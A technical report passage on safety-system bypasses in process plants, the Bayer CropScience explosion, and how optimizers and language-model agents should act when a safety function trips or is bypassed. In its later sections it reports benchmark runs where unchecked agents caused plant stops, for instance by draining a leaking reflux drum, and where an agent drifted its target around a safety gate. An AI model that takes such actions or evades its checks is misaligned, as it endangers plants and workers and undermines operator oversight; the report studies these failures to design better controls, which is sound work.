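Without such limits, an optimizer could even prolong the bypass by pushing the process past its trip point. Elliott describes software that blocks the removal of a bypass while the process is in a potential trip condition, because restoring the SIF would shut the unit down. Operators would then have to bring the process back within the trip point before they could restore the protection.

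A limit on the pressure setpoint alone may not be enough. An optimizer that can't raise the pressure might raise the feed rate instead. The average pressure would stay at 1.00 bar, but the higher feed rate would use up the cooling capacity that the pressure loop needs to correct a pressure rise. During a bypass of the high-pressure SIF, the DCS should therefore also limit the feed rate and the bottom-temperature setpoint.

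## Does running close to trip points lead people to bypass them?

Accident reports show that people bypass safety functions that keep interrupting production. No published case has turned up in which an optimizer, or a deliberate decision to run close to a limit, led to a bypass. If this did happen, the effect could reinforce itself. Trips would become more frequent as the margin shrank, people would respond with bypasses, and the bypasses would keep later trips out of the record from which an optimizer learns the consequences of a high setpoint.

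### The proposed loop

In the example column, the loop would start when an optimizer raises the pressure setpoint from 1.00 to 1.07 bar.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| The column trips more often | Calculation, provided fluctuation causes most demands |
| Each trip costs production and requires a risky restart | An engineering case study and accident reports |
| Operators come under pressure to keep the column running | An accident report and a refinery engineer's account |
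| They bypass the SIF more often or for longer | One clear case of a bypass after repeated trips, without an optimizer |
| The plant records fewer trips | Inference |
| The optimizer keeps the setpoint high or raises it further | Inference |

A trip can be expensive even if nothing breaks. *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations* (Gould, 2025) describes steam equipment at a British refinery that has to warm up and cool down slowly to protect its pipes and valves. Recovering from one unnecessary trip could take several shifts, and losing steam could shut down other parts of the refinery.

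Restarts are also dangerous. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, has published a digest of accidents during start-up and shutdown. It includes a 2001 accident at a BP Amoco plant in Georgia that killed three people, and the 2008 explosion at a Bayer CropScience plant in West Virginia. Bayer was restarting after a planned upgrade, not a trip, so the case shows only the danger of restarts in general.

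How many trips bypasses would hide depends on when people set them. At 1.07 bar, the example column has 2.9 demands a year, so a 60-hour bypass at a random time has only about a 2% chance of hiding one. Bypasses set at random would have to cover half the year to hide half the trips. But if an operator sets a bypass because the pressure is already climbing towards 1.35 bar, even one hour may keep a trip out of the record. The loop therefore requires bypasses that are very long or that people set to avoid an imminent trip.

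The optimizer would also have to learn from trips, in service or when engineers retrain it. The engineers could still find the excursions if they checked the pressure history as well as the trip log, because a bypass doesn't change the measured pressure.

### The Bayer CropScience explosion

CSB's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) describes the best-documented bypasses. On 28 August 2008, a vessel called the residue treater exploded at Bayer's plant in Institute, West Virginia, and killed two workers. The treater used hot solvent to break down leftover methomyl, an insecticide, in a reaction that releases heat. Methomyl breaks down as it arrives if the solvent is hot, but in cold solvent it can build up and later react all at once.

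Interlocks were supposed to keep the feed valve closed until the solvent was hot and circulating. They ran in the distributed control system because the unit had no separate safety instrumented system. The Chemical Safety Board found that there were three bypasses during the start-up.

| Protective function | Reason for the bypass | Was the process close to the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum temperature for feed, 135 °C | The heater reached only about 130 °C | Yes, at earlier start-ups; on the day it was far below |
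| Minimum circulation for feed | Programmers left the bypass on | No sign of it |
| High liquid level in a centrifuge | The trip kept stopping the machine | Yes, because of a fault upstream |

Bypassing the temperature interlock was a habit. The minimum temperature was originally 85 °C, but the methomyl didn't break down well enough at that level, so engineers raised it to 135 °C and added a heater. Operators said the heater fell about 5 °C short. Some therefore bypassed the interlock, opened the feed valve by hand when the solvent was within 5 to 10 °C of the minimum, and let the reaction supply the remaining heat. CSB chairman John Bresland told Congress that the practice was longstanding and that Bayer managers and engineers knew about it.

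On the day of the explosion, nobody filled the vessel with hot solvent before an operator opened the feed valve at about 4 a.m. The vessel exploded at 10:33 p.m., so the bypass could have lasted about 18 and a half hours. The contents were still only 60 to 65 °C when an operator started the circulation pump that evening. CSB estimates that the contents were at least 40% methomyl just before the runaway reaction, while the relief system was designed for less than 2%.

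This case supports the claim that people bypass a function that regularly blocks production. However, the function blocked production because the equipment couldn't reach the permitted range, not because anyone had chosen a small margin to earn more money. The unit could not have started without a bypass or a better heater.

The centrifuge case is closer to the proposed loop, because operators responded to repeated trips with a bypass. The solvent mixture upstream was wrong, so methomyl stayed dissolved instead of forming crystals. The extra liquid raised the level in the centrifuge, and the high-level trip repeatedly stopped the cycle. A relay in the new control system was also faulty, and operators thought the two problems were connected. They bypassed the trip through a supervisor's login that someone had left open, then ran the centrifuge by hand. The trip had been working correctly,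 and the wrong solvent mixture was also sending too much methomyl to the residue treater.

CSB also describes some production pressure. Management had set no deadline for the restart, but stocks of methomyl were running down and demand for the product made from it was rising. Supervisors commonly left their passwords logged in so that operators could bypass safety systems "considered troublesome during startup".

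The residue treater also shows that running near a limit doesn't always lead to a bypass. In normal operation, deposits in its vent pipe sometimes pushed the pressure towards the upper operating limit. Operators could bring it down quickly by connecting a steam line and flushing the pipe, but they had no quick way to get another 5 °C from the heater.

### Offshore inspections

Regulators' records show that poor bypass practice occurs at more than one plant, but they are much weaker evidence of why people bypass safety systems. In 2025 the US offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), inspected five production platforms in the Gulf, each run by a different company. The inspections followed several violations of BSEE's bypass rules, so the platforms may not be typical (BSEE, 2025).

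*BSEE inspections identify safety device bypass management issues* (Bud, 2025) reports that staff had bypassed more devices than necessary, and for longer than necessary. In one case, staff bypassed an entire safety system by mistake during production. The inspectors also found data history software that didn't work. Safety+Health's *Offshore inspections prompt alert on out-of-service safety equipment* reports that several operators had policies for tagging and tracking bypasses but didn't document them adequately. Poor records like these could cause an optimizer trained on a platform's data to miss trips that nobody meant to hide.

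BSEE's *Improperly Bypassed Safety Device Poses Work and Environmental Hazards* reports that on 30 December 2019 inspectors found that someone had disabled a high-level safety device with a zip tie. A penalty list, *CP 2005*, records that the pressure relief valves on two compressors were out of action from 18 to 21 August 2004 because someone had isolated them. Neither case shows why the devices were bypassed or whether the process was running close to a limit.

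Penalty statistics don't show a steady rise in bypassing. Offshore's *Analyzing BSEE violation patterns*, an undated analysis of US cases, counts bypassed or manipulated sensors as a separate category and finds that the number of recent cases is 30% below the long-term average. This is only weak evidence against the idea that running close to trip points leads people to bypass them, because penalties also depend on how often inspectors visit and what they look for.

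Better evidence would come from a survey that recorded the reason for each override and how close the plant was running to the trip point at the time. I have not found such a survey by Britain's HSE, Norway's offshore regulator or the Norwegian research institute SINTEF.

### Other explanations for trips and bypasses

An optimizer that runs closer to the limit may still reduce trips if it also steadies the process. Suppose it cuts the standard deviation of the column's pressure from 0.07 to 0.05 bar and raises the setpoint from 1.00 to 1.05 bar. By Rice's formula, fluctuations would then cause about 250 times fewer trips. If fluctuations had caused most of the trips, operators would have less reason to ask for a bypass.

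Many bypasses are also unrelated to the margin. *Safety Instrumented Bypass Management* (Deshpande) describes the procedure at TOTAL's Port Arthur refinery in Texas and gives three common reasons for a bypass: proof testing, start-up and instrument failure. A technician has to test a transmitter whether the column runs at 1.00 or 1.12 bar. A low-flow SIF prevents a stopped pump from starting, whatever the operating point.

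The refinery's rules nevertheless allow a "controlled" bypass to avoid a trip during a developing upset, provided staff know the cause, have a well-practised way to stabilize the process and get approval. The rules give an instrument fault as an example of a known cause. But an operator could argue that a high setpoint is also a known cause, with a known remedy, and ask for a bypass while the pressure comes down. Deshpande separately names a culture focused on throughput as one of the things that make bypasses hard to manage.

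Instrument faults and tight operation can also combine to cause a trip. If a transmitter reads 0.25 bar too high, it shows 1.25 bar when the column is at 1.00 bar, and the column doesn't trip. At 1.12 bar, it shows 1.37 bar and the column trips. An operator who then bypassed the trip would correctly log "faulty transmitter" as the reason, even though the column would have kept running at the lower setpoint. Counting bypasses by stated reason would therefore miss part of the effect of running closer to the trip point.

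### How to reduce trips without bypassing protection

The most direct remedy is a larger margin. If a column trips repeatedly because its pressure is actually high, the plant can lower the optimizer's maximum setpoint until engineers have found the cause. A good time to do this is when someone asks to bypass the SIF. The plant then responds to repeated trips by moving the process away from the limit, rather than by bypassing the trip as the Bayer centrifuge operators did.

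Sometimes the plant needs better equipment to gain that margin. At Bayer, a heater that could comfortably exceed 135 °C would have removed the reason for the temperature bypass. An optimizer can't provide that heating capacity by choosing a different setpoint.

People need independent evidence before they treat a trip as spurious. Under TOTAL's procedure, operators should not assume an instrument is faulty, even if it has a history of poor reliability, but should confirm the fault by other signs. In its gasoline tank example, operators can compare two independent level transmitters and check whether the level is rising as fast as the flow into the tank implies. Bayer's staff had similar evidence about the centrifuge. Laboratory samples of the liquid leaving it contained up to 4.0% methomyl, eight times the limit, but the staff did not review the results.

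Once engineers have confirmed that trips are spurious, they can fix or replace the instrument, or filter out brief false signals. In AFPM's *Question 33*, a discussion among refinery engineers about fired heaters, Tariq Malik of CITGO objects that a four-second trip delay is too short for an operator to react. Légaré of Andeavor replies that the delay may only be there to let an instrument blip pass. The Andeavor system also uses two-out-of-three voting, which keeps a single false reading from causing a trip and lets technicians test one sensor without bypassing the whole safety instrumented function.

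### A delayed trip with a second threshold

A longer delay can give the control system time to recover from a real upset. Gould works out such a delay for the refinery's steam equipment in an article in PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue*. Water sprays cool the steam to 230 °C before it enters older pipes that can withstand 280 °C. The water comes from a high-pressure and a medium-pressure supply. If the high-pressure supply fails, the medium-pressure one can provide all the water, provided its control valve opens far enough. An immediate trip at 280 °C might shut the equipment down before the valve opens that far.

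Gould, of the engineering company Fluor, therefore proposes two trip points. At 280 °C a timer starts, and the SIF trips only if the steam is still too hot five minutes later. At 400 °C the SIF trips at once. The steam can exceed 280 °C for a few minutes without damage because the pipe wall heats up more slowly.

To check the design, Gould simulated both failures and assumed that the control system did nothing to help.

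| Event after the failure | High-pressure spray fails | Both sprays fail |
|---|---|---|
| Steam reaches 280 °C | 44 seconds | 6 seconds |
| SIF trips | 5 min 44 s, after the delay | 3 min 47 s, at 400 °C |
| Pipe wall would reach 280 °C | 6 min 56 s | 5 min 6 s |
| Time left for the SIF to act | 1 min 12 s | 1 min 19 s |

Gould estimates that the sensor, logic and shut-off valve take 15 to 60 seconds in total, so the SIF would act in time in both cases. The upper trip point also had to be high enough to avoid a trip when only one supply failed. In that simulation, the steam levelled off at 393 °C, just below 400 °C.

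The results come from a design study and don't show how many trips the delay prevented in service. They are also based on equipment that starts at a steady 230 °C. If an optimizer repeatedly let the steam exceed 280 °C for four minutes at a time, it would avoid the trip, but the pipe wall could be hotter at the start of each later excursion and reach its limit sooner. Engineers should therefore count every start of the timer as a warning, even if no trip follows.

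The method works only when the control system has some way to recover. If the example column's condenser fails and the cooling-water valve is already fully open, giving the pressure loop five more minutes won't help. Delays also need the same supervision as bypasses. The violations behind BSEE's 2025 inspections included breaches of its rules on time delays for low-pressure sensors.

### Why a new trip point needs a new safety analysis

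Plant staff who want fewer trips may be tempted to move the trip point instead of the setpoint. If the column runs at 1.07 bar, raising the trip point from 1.35 to 1.42 bar restores the original 0.35 bar margin, but it also brings the trip closer to the pressure at which damage begins.

Engineers call the time from a failure to the resulting accident, if the SIF doesn't act, the process safety time. As PTQ explains, it has two parts:

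process safety time = time to trip + time available for the SIF to act

Moving the trip point doesn't change the total. Every second it adds before the trip leaves one second less for the SIF to act.

Suppose damage to the column begins at 1.50 bar, and a severe fault raises the pressure by 0.15 bar a minute. The SIF has 60 seconds to act if the trip is set at 1.35 bar, but only 32 if it is set at 1.42 bar. A SIF that needs 40 seconds to stop the steam would work in the first case and fail in the second, even though every device would still pass its own test. The usual PFD calculation would also miss the problem, because it covers device failures and not a SIF whose devices all work but act too late.

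A longer delay has the same effect. If someone extended Gould's five-minute delay to six minutes, the SIF would have 12 seconds left to act, less than its fastest estimated response time.

The analysis must fit the hazard. *Applying Process Safety Time Concepts in Process Plant Applications* uses different methods for overfilled vessels, high pressure from excess heat, and high temperature, because the processes and their sensors respond differently. Engineers must also check that the new trip point still leaves room for alarms, relief valves and measurement errors. HSE expects plants to keep controlled records of these settings, even for safety functions with modest reliability targets.

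They also have to check that the plant can operate within the new limit. At Bayer, chemical studies supported raising the limit from 85 to 135 °C, but the heater could not reach 135 °C. Operators fed methomyl at 125 to 130 °C, in effect setting their own lower trip point. This had worked at earlier start-ups, when the vessel already held hot solvent, but no analysis had established that it depended on the solvent.

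## What should the optimizer do when it is told?

When a SIF trips, fixed logic in the DCS should immediately disconnect the optimizer from the affected unit. The optimizer should still receive the trip status, because it may be setting targets for units that are still running. During a bypass, the optimizer can often keep operating, but within tighter limits that the DCS enforces. Support for this arrangement comes from worked examples, studies of partial shutdowns and two 2026 benchmarks of language-model agents. We found no plant trial that compares the alternatives.

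### Four possible responses

The simplest response is to shed the optimizer, which doesn't depend on the learned software's output. But shedding alone doesn't change any targets, so the logic that sheds the optimizer should also move the setpoint to a fallback value, such as 1.00 bar, at a rate the column can follow.

Shedding can improve control. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) tested a language-model agent that chose two purity targets every five minutes for a predictive controller on a simulated 40-stage column. When the feed changed while the column was on specification, the 95th-percentile accumulated purity error was 3.90 with the agent and 0.38 with fixed targets and no agent. In a smaller test, the agent sent its targets to ordinary PID loops, and control was worse than with the same loops at fixed setpoints for all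 four feed disturbances.

The agent did better at bringing the column to specification from an unusual starting state, which is closer to the situation after a restart. Its near-worst error was 59, against 162 for the predictive controller alone. But a second language model completed only 33 of 800 such runs, so the advantage may not carry over to other models.

Freezing means the optimizer stays connected but repeats its last targets. This suits a short gap, such as a few lost status messages, but the last target may already be wrong. If the trip status takes six minutes to arrive, an optimizer that runs every five minutes will have written at least one new target since the trip. The status includes the time of the trip, so the DCS can go back to the target in force before then. Over a longer outage, even a good target becomes unsuitable. The tank in the earlier example would still fill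 in two hours if the optimizer held the flow into it constant.

Rosenthal also shows that freezing can preserve an error. A safety check on the agent's proposals repeated the last accepted target whenever it blocked a new one. In some runs the agent treated a drifting purity as a new specification and moved its target along with it. The early steps passed the check, so the last accepted target had already drifted by the time the check blocked a proposal. At one operating point the check cut the near-worst error from 11.5 to 0.77, but none of the runs examined returned to specification within the hour. After one clarifying instruction was added to the agent's prompt, none of ten repeat runs drifted, compared with six of ten before. A plant that freezes targets for more than a few minutes should therefore use values that engineers have approved in advance.

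Re-optimizing with the tripped unit removed is the only response that adapts the rest of the plant to the outage. Swartz and Balthazaar, in *Dynamic Optimization of an Integrated Multi-Unit System under Failure Conditions*, point out that in a highly integrated plant the loss of one unit can affect others immediately and severely. Chong and Swartz (2009), in *Model-Based Control of Multi-Unit Systems under Partial Shutdown Conditions*, developed a controller for this situation and tested it on a simulated paper mill, where tanks separate the stages that turn wood chips into pulp. The controller chooses flows to maximize

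Σ *C*ₘ ∫ *F*ₘ d*t*

Here *F*ₘ is the flow of material *m*, such as pulp, chips or steam, and *C*ₘ is its price, which is negative for materials the mill consumes. The integral covers both the outage and the recovery. The flow into the stopped unit must be zero during the outage. All tank levels must return to their original values by the end of the recovery. Otherwise, the controller would empty the tanks to sell as much pulp as possible, and the mill would have no reserve for the next shutdown. A second calculation then finds a plan with smaller changes to the flows and about 1% less profit.

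In one test by Chong and Swartz, a unit that removes knots from the pulp stopped for six hours. The controller slowed the digester upstream to keep the tank after it from overflowing, and drew down a later tank to keep the downstream stages running. During the recovery, Chong and Swartz made the incoming pulp more dilute for 15 hours. The original plan then broke the mill's constraints, so the controller has to keep recalculating from new measurements.

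This method requires an estimate of how long the outage will last, which nobody knows right after a trip. Underestimating it is worse than overestimating it. Suppose column A trips and the tank that feeds it has room for 20 cubic metres. The upstream unit sends 10 cubic metres an hour and cannot run below 6. An optimizer that plans for a one-hour outage leaves the flow at 10. If the outage lasts three hours, the tank has room for only 5 cubic metres an hour in the last two hours, so the upstream unit has to shut down as well. If the optimizer had planned for three hours, it would have cut the flow to about 6.7 and kept the unit running. Until someone enters a better estimate, the optimizer should plan for a long outage.

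Re-optimization also needs a model that is valid with the unit out of service. In *Optimal response under partial plant shutdown with discontinuous dynamic models*, Chong and Swartz developed efficient equations for the abrupt changes a partial shutdown causes. A neural network trained only on normal operation would need new training data instead.

Keeping the optimizer running with wider margins makes sense when a unit has less protection than usual, but not when the unit has tripped and the SIS holds the valves. Some predictive controllers can already change their own margins. *Integrating Dynamic Risk Assessment with Explicit Model Predictive Control via Chance-Constrained Programming* (2025) describes one that adjusts its safety thresholds as it updates an estimate of the current risk. Engineers could include a bypass in such an estimate. *Control of a Dynamic Bioreactor with Automated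 Back-Off Calculating Nonlinear MPC* (Dobler and Jäschke, 2026) compares an ordinary controller with one that calculates its own back-off, or margin. But a controller that can tighten a threshold may also be able to loosen it, so the DCS should still enforce the limit in the bypass plan.

Garcia suggests that a control system could run a plant at limited capacity until a failed safety system returns to service. But for a SIF with a PFD of 0.01, one day without protection carries about 27% of a normal year's risk. Wider operating margins can justify keeping the plant running while a repair is finished, but they are a poor reason to run for months without the SIF.

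### A permitted response for each state

The DCS should choose the response based on the status, so that a learned policy doesn't have to determine how much authority it has. The following table is a starting point for engineers to adapt to their own hazard analysis.

| State of the SIF | On the protected unit | On connected units |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Optimize within normal limits | Optimize within normal limits |
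| Tripped | Shed; requests track actual values | Re-optimize without the unit if engineers have tested this; otherwise use fallback targets |
| Bypassed, with operating limits in the bypass plan | Keep running within those limits | Keep running, with any feed limits from the plan |
| Bypassed, with no such limits | Shed and move to fallback targets | Keep running, but don't raise the feed to the protected unit |
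| Start-up override active | Shed until the override clears, unless engineers have written limits for start-up | Allow for the unit's changing flows |
| Degraded | Keep running, with limits that match the remaining voting | Optimize within normal limits |
| Unknown | Freeze for a few minutes, then shed | Freeze flows to and from the unit, then use fallback targets |

If several SIFs affect the same valve or setpoint, the strictest response applies. After a partial trip, the optimizer should normally lose control of every loop on the unit, including those whose valves still respond, because its model of the unit is wrong even for these valves. With the steam off, for example, a change in reflux has a different effect on the column.

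A spurious trip belongs in the "tripped" row. It stops the same valves as a real one, and engineers can establish the cause later.

### Returning after a reset

The optimizer should return to a unit only when all of these conditions hold:

1. The SIS has recently confirmed that the SIF is healthy. A normal pressure reading is not enough, because the trip is latched.
2. A person has reset the SIF and completed the restart.
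3. The optimizer's requests and its estimate of the process match what the plant actually received during the outage. This prevents the surges that can follow a reset.
4. The unit has been steady for longer than its slowest loop takes to settle.
5. An operator has switched the optimizer back on, at first with narrow limits and small steps.

The benchmark is more permissive about resets. Its agent may request a reset of some SIFs, and once the faults are over, a simulated shift operator makes a request every five minutes to reset any that remain latched. This works in a simulator that has already removed the fault. In a real plant, software that repeated the request every five minutes could restart equipment before anyone knew why it had tripped.

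For the fourth condition, half an hour of steady running would be a reasonable minimum for the column. Vyas and Mercangöz report that in tests with small setpoint changes, the eight loops took between 8 and 33 minutes to settle. The slowest loop on the column, which controls the bottom temperature, took 15.5 minutes.

The rest of the plant can take much longer to recover. After the six-hour outage in the paper mill, Chong and Swartz allowed about 45 hours to bring the tanks back to their normal levels. They used a special shutdown controller throughout that time before returning the mill to its standard control system. An ordinary optimizer that resumed as soon as the unit restarted could have started with one tank nearly full and another nearly empty.

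If the same SIF trips again within a day of the optimizer's return, the optimizer should stay off that unit until an engineer has reviewed its requests. Otherwise it could cause the same trip several times, even if every return condition is met before each return.

### Is it enough to disable the optimizer?

A plant could have the DCS disable the optimizer whenever a SIF trips, instead of sending the optimizer a status signal. Fixed logic responds the same way every time, and engineers can check it during a proof test. It also reacts sooner. In the earlier example of signal delays, the trip reaches the DCS in about two seconds but may take six minutes to reach the optimizer.

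One cost of shedding is that a false status disconnects the optimizer needlessly. Suppose a plant has 50 SIFs, each SIF produces two false alarms a year, and each false alarm disconnects the optimizer from the example column for four hours. The optimizer earns an extra $80,000 a year, or about $9 an hour, by running the column at 1.016 bar instead of 1.00 bar. The hundred needless disconnections would therefore cost about $3,700 a year. At $200,000 per trip, the logic would break even if it prevented one trip every 55 years.

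Needless shedding does more harm where the optimizer has taken over work from operators. If the policy at the ENEOS plant shed during an upset, operators would have to adjust the valves by hand again, which they might not have practised for years. A failed gateway could also set all 50 SIFs to "unknown" at once and disconnect the optimizer from the whole plant. The table therefore allows a short freeze before the optimizer sheds when a status is unknown.

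A false "healthy" status is more dangerous, and neither approach handles it well because both rely on the same signal. The DCS can catch some cases by comparing the status with measurements. If the SIF's status is "healthy" but no steam flows through an open valve, the DCS should treat the status as unknown.

The strongest reason to tell the optimizer about a trip is that the trip affects connected units. If column A trips and fixed logic only disconnects the optimizer, the upstream unit keeps sending 10 cubic metres an hour into a tank that nothing is emptying. Engineers can add a rule that cuts this flow whenever A trips, which is practical for a few units. But ten units that can trip independently need ten such rules, plus 45 more for pairs that are down together. An informed optimizer can calculate the new flows for any combination, provided its model covers it.

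For a single column with no important connections to other units, disabling the optimizer after a trip is enough. For a group of units that share steam, feed or tanks, fixed logic should remove the tripped unit from the optimizer's control, and the optimizer should receive the unit's status so that it can replan the rest. The DCS should still limit the optimizer's actions on the remaining units, because it can plan badly even with correct information.

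During a bypass, the optimizer needs to receive its new limits, though it doesn't strictly need the reason for the change. If the DCS holds the setpoint at 1.00 bar without notifying the optimizer, which keeps requesting 1.035 bar, the optimizer will treat the difference as a disturbance, as it does after an unreported trip.

### Tests with language-model agents

In 2026, Vyas and Mercangöz published the most relevant experiments, which tested language-model agents on their simulated reactor and column. The plant has 11 SIFs, and each of the 20 fault scenarios contains one to three faults. Without an agent, 18 of the scenarios stopped the plant. In those 18, the faults lasted until at least ten minutes past the time of that stop, so an agent could not succeed by waiting for them to end.

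They tested four language models with five ways of checking the agent's proposals:

- **No check** beyond the form and range of each command.
- **A language-model judge**, which is a second call to the same model that approves or rejects the proposal.
- **A digital twin**, a simulated copy of the plant that runs for 30 minutes with the proposal and without it.
- **Fixed checks**, which are rules about the evidence, hazard, authority and procedure behind each proposal.
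- **Fixed checks plus simulation**, which adds a 30-minute simulation to the same rules.

The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop.

| Check | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Language-model judge | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Digital twin | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed checks | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Fixed checks plus simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

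GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 and Mistral had 5 to 8 stops with checked actions and 7 each without the check, so most of the improvement over the 18 stops with no agent came from having an agent. Many of the recoveries were simple, such as starting the standby pump when the main pump failed. Each combination ran only once, so a difference of one or two stops could easily be chance.

The checks mattered more for Llama, the smallest model. It had 13 stops with no check, 7 with fixed checks and 15 with the judge. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, the unchecked agent did nothing, while the agent with fixed checks started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes. The fixed checks require a structured record for each action and give reasons when they reject one. This may have guided the model towards a useful command, so the result doesn't show that blocking bad actions caused the improvement.

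The digital twin and fixed checks also helped GPT-5 nano in a separate series in which it could act every five minutes for as long as the monitor detected a fault. The plant stopped 9 times with no check, 11 times with the judge, and 5 times with either the digital twin or fixed checks. Frequent action gives an agent more chances to do harm. In one unchecked run, the agent responded to a blocked hydrogen vent on the reactor by repeatedly cutting the feed and changing the pressure setpoint. After the vent fault had ended, the column's reflux drum ran low, which stopped the plant. In another, the agent lowered the level setpoint of a leaking reflux drum, which drained it faster. The plant stopped 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes without an agent.

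More information did not reliably prevent such mistakes. Vyas and Mercangöz repeated six of the failed scenarios with extra details about the control loops and the process. In several trials, GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini still proposed more reflux while the drum was draining. Putting a trip status in an agent's prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will respond sensibly to it.

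The fixed checks include a simple version of the state table, with three operating modes but none for a bypass. The plant is in normal mode until the monitor confirms a fault or a SIF latches, which puts it in upset mode. In upset mode an agent may still change setpoints, so it can help the rest of the plant after a partial trip. A trip that stops the plant puts it in emergency mode, in which the rules reject every setpoint change. This is sensible because a new setpoint can't restart the stopped equipment but could cause a surge at the reset.

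A plant stop ends the simulated run, so the ban on setpoint changes can't have affected the results in the table. An agent most needs the trip status when a SIF has latched and the plant keeps running, which happened in two of the 20 scenarios without an agent.

The simulation in the last row of the table uses a scaled margin:

margin = (limit − value)/(limit − normal value)

The margin is 1 at normal operation and 0 at the limit. The check rejects a plan that crosses a limit or makes the smallest margin more than 0.2 lower than doing nothing would. For the column pressure, a 0.2 drop in margin is 0.07 bar. In the earlier example with large fluctuations, raising the setpoint by that much made demands on the SIF about 90 times as frequent. The allowance may be reasonable for a short recovery, but it is too large for steady operation.

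Simulated time also stops while the agent decides, so slow checks don't delay its actions in the simulation. When no agent intervened, a failed reflux pump stopped the plant 6.9 minutes after the failure. With the digital twin, Mistral took an average of 6.75 minutes per decision, so in real time its action would have come too late or almost too late. GPT-5 nano with fixed checks took 28 seconds. The digital twin was also unrealistically accurate, because it copied the plant perfectly and started from its true state, including any active faults. A real twin might not include the fault causing the trouble.

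In the four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, a separate search found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within its limits, and selected escalation instead. An agent needs the option to escalate, because sometimes the best response is an early call to the operator or a controlled shutdown.

All five configurations gave the agent the safety status, so the benchmark compared ways of checking actions but did not measure the value of the status signal. To measure it, researchers could run the same faults with and without the SIF states in the agent's inputs, and let each run continue through the trip and reset.

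### A specification set on a safety limit

The safety check in Rosenthal's study, published in July 2026, is a simulation gate. Each time the agent proposes new purity targets, the gate copies the current state of the simulated column and runs the copy forward for 30 minutes with those targets. It checks the result against nine limits on purity, liquid levels, flows and valves. If the copy breaks any limit, the gate blocks the proposal and keeps the last targets it accepted.

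In its main test, the gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, 534 of them because its upper limit for the top product's purity was 0.99, the same as the specification. After most feed changes, the controller below the agent settled between 0.00004 and 0.0006 above the specification. The product was practically on target, but the gate treated it as a violation whatever the agent proposed.

In 221 of the 590 cases, the gate blocked the specification and replaced it with an identical one. At one operating point with low feed, which had been one of the best-behaved without the gate, the gate rejected the first proposal in all 50 runs. It had no earlier target to fall back on, so every run ended there. A gate in a real plant would need a default target for this case.

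In 318 of the 590 blocks, the gate replaced an off-specification proposal with the specification, which often improved control at the normal operating point. But only 56 of the 590 blocks had a cause other than the 0.99 limit, so at least 262 of these replacements happened because the limit was too tight, not because the gate had detected a bad proposal. If engineers moved the specification away from the limit, the gate might let some of these proposals through. The agent would then need better instructions, or the gate would need a rule about staying close to the specification.

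Rosenthal nevertheless recommends moving the specification inside the limit as the first remedy, by an amount based on how far the controller normally settles from its target. If the offsets stayed as measured, a target of 0.9893 would leave just enough room. This remedy has not been tested.

The same problem can arise with the limits a DCS applies during a bypass. Suppose the bypass plan sets a maximum pressure of 1.00 bar for the example column, and the DCS sheds the optimizer whenever the measured pressure exceeds it. With the setpoint also at 1.00 bar, ordinary fluctuation would take the pressure over the limit about half the time, and operators would soon want to switch the logic off. The DCS should cap the setpoint at 1.00 bar and shed the optimizer only at a higher measured pressure. That pressure should be far enough above the setpoint to allow for normal fluctuation but low enough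 to leave time to respond before 1.35 bar.
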